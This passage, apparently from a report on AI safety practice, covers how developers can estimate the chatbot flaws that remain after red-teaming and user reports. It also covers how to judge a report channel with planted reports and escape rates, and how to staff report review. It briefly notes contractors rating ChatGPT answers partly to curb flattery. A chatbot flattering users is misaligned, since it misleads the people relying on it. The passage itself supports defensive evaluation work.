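In the first row, the groups mostly look in different places, so they have few findings in common and the estimate of 200 is too high. In the last row, both groups find the easy flaws, and their large overlap makes it seem that they have found much of what exists, although more than 500 hard flaws remain. *STAR* (2024), a paper on how to organise red-teaming, warns that testers with open-ended instructions may drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. Both errors can affect the same chatbot, and the counts alone don't show which is larger.

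Staff also have to decide when two findings are the same flaw. The lost unit and the lost allergy could count as two flaws or as one faulty summary. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives this ambiguity and the lack of independence as reasons the fish method doesn't work for flaws found by automated software testing. If staff failed to recognise six of the 12 matches, the estimate would double to 400.

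If a red team reads user reports and then reproduces the same flaws, the overlap will grow and the estimate of remaining flaws will fall, even though nobody has found anything new. The developer should therefore count only what each group found before hearing from the other. It should also use findings from a single version, because the method estimates the flaws left in code that isn't changing, as *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) points out.

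More groups would improve the estimates. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates in software inspection. A developer could treat staff, outside experts, automated attacks and users as four sources, though they wouldn't be equally skilled or fully independent.

*Crowdtesting* (2018) uses a version of the method to decide when a company can stop paying a crowd to test its software. The company can stop when the estimated total number of bugs equals the number found. This rule would be risky for a chatbot because the 550 hard flaws would barely affect the calculation. A developer would do better to use the estimate to compare similar kinds of failure and send testers where the overlap is smallest.

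### Judging the channel

The number of reports can fall because the product improved or because the report button is hidden, so a developer can't use it to judge a reporting channel. Five other measures are more useful together than separately.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted reports | Share of invented reports that reach the right person | Clear, well-written reports are too easy |
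| Time to first human reading | Time from arrival until a person opens the report | Leaving out unread reports hides the longest waits |
| Share reproduced | Share of investigated reports whose failure engineers can repeat | Staff can raise it by choosing easy cases |
| Share first found outside | Share of confirmed flaws that outsiders found before staff did | It falls to zero if the channel stops working |
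| Repeat failures | Share of repaired flaws that return | It looks low if nobody tests for them |

Planted reports are the most direct test, because the developer knows what should happen to them. *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes a similar method for software, in which a company adds flaws to a program to see how many its testers find. If 42 of 50 planted reports reached the right team, the success rate would be 84%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 92%. Some of the reports should be as hard to sort as Allan Brooks's emails about tractor beams. Staff should know that the developer plants reports, but not which ones, and the developer should remove the planted reports before counting real failures.

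Reading time runs from when a user submits a report to when a staff member reads it, so an automatic receipt doesn't count. The slowest cases matter more than the median. If staff read 90 of 100 reports within an hour and the other ten after a month, the median is under an hour, but one of those ten may concern an overdose.

Teams that publish the share of user reports they reproduced should also give the number of attempts per report, since three failed attempts are little evidence that a flaw isn't real. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures whether a flaw appears again in independent trials and has experts check a sample of findings for false positives. Teams that handle user reports could do both.

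In security, the "escape rate" is the share of vulnerabilities first found in a live product. In the earlier example, users alone found 28 of the 88 known flaws, and they may have been first to find some of the 12 that both groups found, so the escape rate is between 32% and 45%. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) explains that the measure needs a clear release date, which a continuously updated product doesn't have. The paper suggests using the time when a person approves a change instead.

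*After Cheap Discovery* also defines "remediation coverage", the number of repaired flaws divided by the number identified. If the developer had repaired 66 of its 88 known flaws, its coverage would be 75%, and it would be knowingly offering a product with 22 unrepaired flaws. Those flaws would be as dangerous to users as if nobody had found them.

### How much staff can read

All of this work depends on having enough people to read reports. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to *AI Psychosis*. This was an uncertain estimate based on what OpenAI detected in conversations, not a count of user reports, and members of the company's advisory council on wellbeing didn't know how it had arrived at the figure. Spending five minutes on one conversation from each of these people each week would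 take nearly 1,200 full-time reviewers.

OpenAI already pays people to read conversations for another purpose. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* relays a report by the news site 404 Media that hundreds of contractors read excerpts from ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted and rate several possible answers from one to seven. The work is partly meant to make ChatGPT less flattering. Software removes identifying details first, but OpenAI acknowledged that the software can miss some. More reading would therefore increase the risk to users' privacy as well as the wage bill.

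A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, if a team can handle 100 reports a day and receives 90, the average time from receiving a report to finishing it is 1/(100 − 90) of a day, or 2.4 hours. With 99 reports a day, the average rises to a full day. With 110, the backlog grows by ten reports a day and reaches 3,650 after a year. A team that is already fully busy on ordinary days will fall behind as soon as a faulty update brings in more complaints.

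The order in which staff read reports then matters. In the simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, a report's priority depends on how easily people could encounter the problem and how much damage it could do, but not on how much work the report needs. The typical expert report needs about 4.5 times as much work as one from the public. A developer that copied this rule could spend a week on one difficult report while dozens of quick ones waited. Cebrian and colleagues also tried spreading attention across different types of risk, but found that this could also neglect problems reported by the wider public.

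A developer can save time by assigning all reports about a single fault to one person and using software to attach and replay the conversation before anyone opens the case. But people still have to read the severe reports, which may describe suicides or abuse. Ren and colleagues found that marginalised workers did a disproportionate share of the work of moderating harmful content, sometimes with little support from their employers. When planning how many reports a team can handle, a developer should allow time for breaks, counselling and moving people to other work.
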